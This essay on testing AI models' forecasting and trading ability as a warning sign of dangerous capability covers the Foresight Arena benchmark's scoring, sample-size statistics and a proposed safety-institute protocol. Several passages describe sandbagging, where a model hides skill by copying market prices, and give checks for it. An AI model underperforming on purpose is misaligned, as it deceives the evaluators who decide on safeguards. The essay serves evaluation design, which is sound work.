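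In April 2025, the Bank of England warned that firms using similar AI trading models might all sell in a crisis. It also described a model that learns that turmoil is profitable and acts to cause it. This is close to a concern about dangerous capability, since the model would need to predict how its actions affect other people and act despite the harm to them. But the Bank was concerned with the resulting crash, and did not propose treating a model's profits as evidence of its other capabilities.

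In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed conflict-of-interest rules for brokers and advisers that use predictive software to steer customers. It withdrew the proposal in 2025.

CFA Institute's *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (2026) recommends that firms stress-test their strategies and avoid relying on similar systems, for the sake of stability. It also identifies a problem with using profit as a signal. If many models trade on the same chance pattern, their orders can move prices and make the pattern seem real for a while. During that time, the models could all report good results without any of them having learned something true about the world.

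AI safety institutes test models but can't see the trades in brokerage accounts. Financial regulators can, though they have no reason to know what a model could do outside finance. A regulator that found an account with returns it couldn't explain could ask the owner what made the trading decisions and pass the answer to a safety institute. This would need an agreement between the two bodies, but hardly any new data.

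### What a trading evaluation needs

An institute that tests a model directly can avoid most of these problems, because it controls what the model sees and keeps every result. A useful test would have to meet at least seven requirements.

| Requirement | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The tester seals each forecast before anyone knows the outcome | Somebody drops or changes the bad forecasts |
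| The tester scores it against the market price at that moment | A model looks skilled for repeating what everyone knows |
| The questions cover many unrelated subjects | One theme, such as rising technology shares, decides the result |
| The model has no advantage in speed or private data | A fast connection or an insider's tip looks like foresight |
| The tester subtracts trading costs | A tiny edge looks profitable |
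| The model has good tools and plenty of computing | A poor set-up hides what it can do |
| The tester checks for deliberate underperformance | A model that recognises the test hides what it can do |

Speed is the hardest advantage to remove, since a model can read a news story seconds after it appears. One solution is to score each forecast against both the market price when the tester sealed the forecast and the price a day later. If the model beats only the first price, it probably just read the news sooner than other traders. If it also beats the second, its forecast included something that the market price still didn't reflect.

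A test for dangerous capability should give the model much more help than Zhang and colleagues gave the models in their real-money contest, because anyone who wanted to misuse a model would build the best system they could around it. But a model with more tools has more ways to do damage. In the contest, the models could use only approved tools and could not borrow money or move it between accounts, and people monitored them throughout. A test in which the model only gives probabilities is safer still, because the model never needs an account.

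Deliberate underperformance is particularly easy to hide in this kind of test. To appear harmless, a model can repeat the market price, which makes its lead over the price exactly zero, the same as for a model with no insight. Good models also do this without deliberately underperforming, as GPT-4.5 did when it nearly copied the prices it was given.

A tester can check whether a model is holding back by asking for two forecasts on each question, first without the market price and then with it. Averaging the first forecasts with the market price might give better predictions than the price alone. If it does, but the model's second forecasts just repeat the price, the model may be holding back or giving its own forecasts too little weight, and the tester can investigate. The tester can also describe half of the questions as work for a paying customer and see if the answers improve. Neither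 check would catch a model that underperforms consistently across settings.

### Foresight Arena

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a proposed benchmark, already meets several of these requirements. AI agents forecast events on the prediction market Polymarket without trading. Each round has about seven questions, chosen from heavily traded markets.

An agent seals its forecasts by combining them with a secret random number, turning the result into a short code, and publishing the code on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can quietly edit. The code doesn't reveal the forecasts. After the deadline, the agent publishes the forecasts and the secret number, and anyone can check that they produce the same code. This prevents an agent from copying its rivals' forecasts or changing its own afterwards.

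The benchmark then compares the agent's Brier score with the score of the market price at the deadline:

Alpha Score = market's Brier score − agent's Brier score

Despite its name, the Alpha Score measures accuracy, not investment return. In the earlier invented example, the market gave a 60% chance that a government would fall, the AI gave 80%, and the government fell. The AI's Alpha Score on that question is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Unlike trading profit, the score doesn't depend on how much the agent would have bet, and an agent gets the best expected score by giving its honest probability.

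How many questions the test needs depends on how far the agent disagrees with the market. If d is the gap between the forecast and the price, and q is the true chance of the event, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that luck typically moves the score on one question by

2 × d × √(q(1 − q))

This is at most d, which it reaches when q is 50%. If the agent's forecasts are right on average, its expected score is d². The t-statistic after n unrelated questions near 50% is therefore roughly

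t ≈ d² / (d/√n) = d × √n

An agent that correctly disagrees with the market by 10 percentage points would typically reach t = 2 after 400 questions. The size of the disagreement corresponds to a trader's Sharpe ratio, and the number of questions corresponds to the number of years.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many forecasts are needed for an 80% chance of detecting an edge. They assume that the agent differs from the price by 15 points, however large its edge is. This is reasonable for an edge of about 0.02, but an agent with accurate probabilities and a smaller edge would differ from the price by less, and luck would affect its score less. The last column adjusts for this.

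| True Alpha Score | Gap from the price, if the agent's probabilities are accurate | Forecasts needed, in Foresight Arena's estimate | Forecasts needed, allowing for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 7 points | 5,567 | 1,240 |
| 0.01 | 10 points | 1,392 | 620 |
| 0.02 | 14 points | 348 | 310 |
| 0.05 | 22 points | 56 | 120 |

Foresight Arena's estimates are thus too pessimistic about small edges and too optimistic about large ones. Foresight Arena estimates that 200 rounds could fit into a year. That would give about 1,400 forecasts, enough for a good chance of detecting an edge as small as 0.005.

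They also simulated 50 rounds, or about 350 forecasts per agent. The agents are named after real models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but the names are placeholders, so the results don't measure those models' ability. An agent that guessed at random did far worse than the market, with a t-statistic of −7.2. Three agents had real information that the market lacked, yet their Alpha Scores were only 0.003 to 0.005 and the best t-statistic was 1.37. Judging by how much the best agent's results varied, about 1,200 forecasts would have given an 80% chance of detecting its edge. This is close to the last column of the table and far below the roughly 5,800 that the designers' formula gives for an edge of that size.

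Anyone can enter the contest, so an owner could register a hundred agents and advertise only the best. The designers of the public record overlook this when they argue that owners can't report their results selectively, since nobody can delete a forecast.

### Other tests of the same models

Ordinary forecasting benchmarks such as ForecastBench can show progress long before that progress would earn a trader anything, because they don't require a model to beat the market price. A test against the market price becomes informative later, when models forecast about as well as the market.

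The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures earning ability with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. People compare each AI agent's work with a professional's and count how often it is at least as good. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

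With 240 projects in the index, chance differences in which projects were included would typically change the gap between two models by about four percentage points. The 20-point lead is therefore far too large to be luck, and one round of testing was enough to establish it.

| Test | Time needed to recognise a clear difference | Main cost | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading with real money | Years, unless the edge is very large | Losses, fees and waiting | Prediction, sensible bets and good execution |
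| Forecasts scored against prices | Months | Computing and a supply of questions | Knowledge that the market lacks |
| Ordinary forecasting benchmark | Weeks to months | Computing and a supply of questions | Good judgement about events |
| Remote Labor Index | One round of projects | People to judge the work | Ability to finish varied paid jobs |

The index is also more relevant to some kinds of danger. A system that can complete 41% of varied freelance jobs can probably do much of the routine work that a fraudster or a hostile government would otherwise pay people for. It could also earn money by selling that work, and demand for it would be harder to exhaust than the profit from a mispriced contract. But the jobs don't include opponents trying to stop the worker, and most don't require predicting how people will react. Forecasts scored against prices would provide some evidence of that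 predictive ability.

None of these tests measures harm directly. A market test makes most sense as a check for unusual understanding of the world that the direct tests were not designed to find.

### Trading in the labs' safety frameworks

AI developers publish frameworks that list which abilities would make them add safeguards or delay a release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists other abilities that the company was studying but had not yet set thresholds for, including acting independently over long periods, copying itself, and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Neither list includes trading or forecasting.

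Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and models that resist human control, rather than trading. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which doesn't depend on trading either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for risk reports and outside reviewers. The company could include market test results in such a report without making them a threshold.

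The labs have good reason to prefer direct measures. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level below critical for cyber capabilities, and later announced that it could not rule out critical capabilities in a newer model. It reached this conclusion from test results and expert assessments, and published it the next day. A trading record would not have shown OpenAI which ability had improved.

### A protocol with numbers

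A safety institute that still wants a market test as an additional alarm could use six subject areas: elections and laws, economic statistics, public health, weather and harvests, company results, and technology. It would ask 200 questions in each area over 12 weeks, or 1,200 in total. It would leave out sports, cryptocurrency, questions that insiders could settle, and markets where the gap between buying and selling prices is more than 4 cents.

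The model would search a saved copy of the web from which the institute had removed market prices. It would give a first forecast, see the price, and give a second forecast, which the institute would seal and score against that price. Any missing forecast would count as a failed test of the whole system. If the institute allowed $10 of computing per question, about 17 times FutureSearch's estimate of its own cost, testing each model would cost $12,000.

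Some questions would overlap, because one election can affect several markets. The institute could cautiously treat the 1,200 questions as 600 unrelated ones. It would investigate a model whose second forecasts beat the price with a t-statistic of at least 2.5, then repeat the test with 1,200 new questions and require a t-statistic of at least 2. A model's chances of setting off the alarm for questions near 50% would be as follows.

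| Model's true Alpha Score | Typical t-statistic | Chance of passing the first round | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 48% | 32% |
| 0.02 | 3.5 | 83% | 77% |

False alarms would be very rare, but the test would miss about two in three models with the smaller edge. An institute that worried more about missing a capable model could lower the first threshold to 2. It would then have to repeat the test for about one in 44 unskilled models, which would add little work.

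The institute should also look at the six areas separately. A model with an equal edge of 0.02 in every area would beat the price in at least five of them about 92% of the time. A model with a strong edge in only one area would do so about 20% of the time, because it would need luck in the others. Before treating the edge as real, the institute should subtract trading costs and check that the edge remains when measured against the next day's price.

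If the model passed once, the institute would tell the developer and, within two weeks, run direct tests of hacking, persuasion and long-term planning against opponents. If it passed again with an edge in at least five areas, the developer would stop giving it new independent access to money, computers or the open internet until those tests were finished. If the edge were in only one area, the institute would first look for leaked answers or special data. The institute would have to forbid its staff and the developer's from trading on the forecasts, which could be worth far more than the $12,000 they cost.

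The two rounds would take about six months in total, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. The institute could start earlier if the developer gave it access while the model was still in internal use. Otherwise the developer should apply the same limits to the model's successors until they had gone through the direct tests themselves.
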